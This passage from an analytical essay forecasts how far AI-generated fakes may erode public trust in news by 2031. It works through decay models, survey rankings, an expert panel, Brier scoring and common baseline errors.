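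Very slow recovery is much less alarming if the pressure fades. Suppose *s* starts at 0.02 sd and falls by a fifth every year. With a half-life of ten years, the gap peaks at about 0.06 sd after eight years and shrinks to 0.02 sd after thirty, instead of climbing towards 0.30 sd. With a half-life of fifty years, it peaks at about 0.08 sd.

*s* can also fall if fakes become so good that hardly anyone discovers them. The forecast for trust would then improve while the epistemic damage got worse.

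### The chance of 20% in 2031

The pressure will have lasted nine years by September 2031, counting from 2023. At a trust level of 29%, one standard deviation is about 45 points. The results below use the illustrative weights on half-lives and a five-point spread around the baseline.

| New damage each year | Expected loss by 2031 | Chance of 20% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 5% |
| 0.01 sd | 2 points | 12% |
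| 0.02 sd | 4 points | 24% |

Nobody has measured *s* in the general population. Weighting the three rows equally gives a forecast of about 14%. Someone who thinks Americans have already absorbed the news about fakes should choose a lower number, and someone who expects a string of damaging hoaxes should choose a higher one.

A forecaster who predicts that trust will return to above 40% because people adapt is predicting a reversal of the long decline. By this calculation, that forecast has about a 1% chance of being right even if AI does no lasting damage.

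### Rankings and expert panels

The World Economic Forum publishes perhaps the most widely quoted outlook on misinformation. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "misinformation and disinformation" second among 33 risks over two years and fourth over ten. The ranking comes from 1,105 business leaders, officials, academics and others, who each rated the likely severity of at least one risk from 1 to 7. Each risk's final score is the simple average of its ratings.

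An average severity isn't a probability, and a rank is even less informative. IISD, a sustainability research institute, reported that misinformation was first on the two-year list in 2025. It fell to second in 2026 because geoeconomic confrontation (the use of weapons such as tariffs and sanctions) climbed eight places. In the 2026 survey, misinformation also rose one place on the ten-year list. We can't tell from the ranks alone whether respondents became more or less worried about misinformation.

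The survey's respondents also picked the single risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and 7% picked misinformation. This doesn't mean there was a 7% chance of a crisis, because the figure would have been zero if every respondent had thought misinformation slightly less likely than war.

The ranking also does not concern trust. Misinformation could be severe because voters believe it, without harming trust until they found out. The 2025 ranking covered the period to 2027, but no survey result in 2027 could prove it wrong.

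An expert panel came closer to a real forecast. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each of 24 risks, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm by late 2030. False information was among the five risks with the highest expected severity if governments and companies carry on as they are.

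The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in that case. With "pragmatic mitigations", it put every risk above 5% but only five above 10%. False information was not one of the five, so the panel gave it a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with reasonable precautions.

These are probabilities with a date, which is a clear improvement on a ranking. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. The forecast would come true if fraudsters with cloned voices stole $101 billion by 2030, even if trust did not change. If half the population stopped believing any recording, judges could disagree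 about whether that counted as a catastrophe.

The two scenarios are also hard to check, because by 2030 the world will have taken some precautions and neglected others, and each side could say that its scenario never happened. Saeri and colleagues rightly treat the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The figures are a reason to take large harms from false information seriously, but they don't cover how fast trust recovers, so a forecaster can't derive *s* or a half-life from them.

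In 2025, when trust in the media reached a record low of 28%, Gallup wrote that it could fall further, given how little young Democrats trusted the media, unless Republican trust rebounded. Republican trust rebounded within a year, and overall trust rose to 33%. Because Gallup said only that trust "could" fall, no outcome would have proved the prediction wrong, so it deserves little credit as a forecast. But Gallup did identify the condition that decided the result, which is missing from many more confident statements about trust.

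To compare forecasters properly, a judge needs probabilities and a scoring rule. The common Brier score is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If trust stays above 20% in 2031, a forecast of 14% scores 0.02 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If trust falls to 20%, they score 0.74 and 0.25. A single question shows little about who is the better forecaster. If 14% were always the right answer, it would take about 200 separate questions to distinguish reliably between someone who says 14% and someone who says 24%.

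### Common errors

Some of these mistakes make lasting damage look more likely and others make recovery look more likely. Most leave a visible sign.

- The baseline starts at a peak. Hölig, Behre and colleagues (2026), in *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026*, found that 46% of German internet users trust most news, down from 53% in 2021. That looks like a seven-point loss during the spread of AI. But 2021 was an unusually high year, and the 2026 figure is slightly above those for 2023 and 2024. The sign is a forecast that changes a lot when the first year moves by one or two.
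- The baseline starts in a trough. An optimist who counts American trust from its 2025 low can announce a recovery.
- The question changed. On the Pew Research Center's measure, trust in national news organisations was 75% in July 2019 and 65% in November of that year. Eddy notes that the wording has changed over time. A sudden step between two polls a few months apart, with no event to explain it, is a reason to read the questionnaires.
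- Worry stands in for distrust. The share of Germans who doubt that they can tell fact from fabrication online jumped from 42% to 49% in a year, as Hölig and colleagues report. General trust in news held steady, and trust in the news people use themselves was 58%, up from 53% in 2024.
- The headline hides a shift among the distrustful. The American headline figure was the same in 2016 and 2023, but in Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* the share with no trust at all rises from 27% to 39%. By 2025 that share had dropped to 34%, even though the headline figure had fallen too.
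- A half-life for a finished shock is applied to a continuing one. The sign is a forecast of steady recovery that contains no estimate of next year's damage. The reverse also happens, when someone multiplies one bad year by thirty and allows for no recovery.
- The half-life comes only from famous cases. The sign is a list of precedents in which no shock faded.

### What should change the forecast

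Economists could test the weights directly by repeating the newspaper quiz experiment. They would give about 12,500 new readers one of the two quizzes and survey them again after two years. If the AI quiz again lowered trust by 0.05 sd, the remaining gap would be 0.013 sd in the fast case and more than 0.04 sd in the slow ones. The survey would have about a 10% chance of detecting this gap in the fast case, 68% with a half-life of ten years and 78% with a half-life of fifty.

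If the survey detected a gap, Bayes' rule would change the weights from 50%, 35% and 15% to about 13%, 59% and 29%. The share of a shock expected to remain after ten years would rise from 31% to 54%. If the survey found nothing, the weights would become 75%, 19% and 6%, and the share would drop to 14%. A result this early could hardly distinguish ten years from fifty.

Other observations bear mainly on *s*.

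| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Trust falls more in countries where people see more fakes, after allowing for politics | Raise *s* |
| Calling a real video a deepfake protects politicians clearly better than a plain denial | Raise *s* |
| The same quiz costs new readers less trust than it did in 2025 | Lower *s*, unless their trust was already lower before the quiz |
| Readers start to recognise and rely on credited or verified pictures | Lower *s* |
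| People lie more in repeated experiments on honesty | Raise *s* and put more weight on fifty years |
| Trust recovers while people get worse at telling true news from false | Expect less distrust but more epistemic damage |

The 2031 poll would change these beliefs only moderately. If a forecaster starts with equal weight on no pressure, pressure of 0.01 sd a year and pressure of 0.02 sd a year, a reading of 20% or lower would cut the probability of no pressure from 33% to about 12%. A reading of 29%, exactly on the old trend, would raise it only to about 40%, because the pressure might be real but small or fading quickly, or a political swing might have hidden it.
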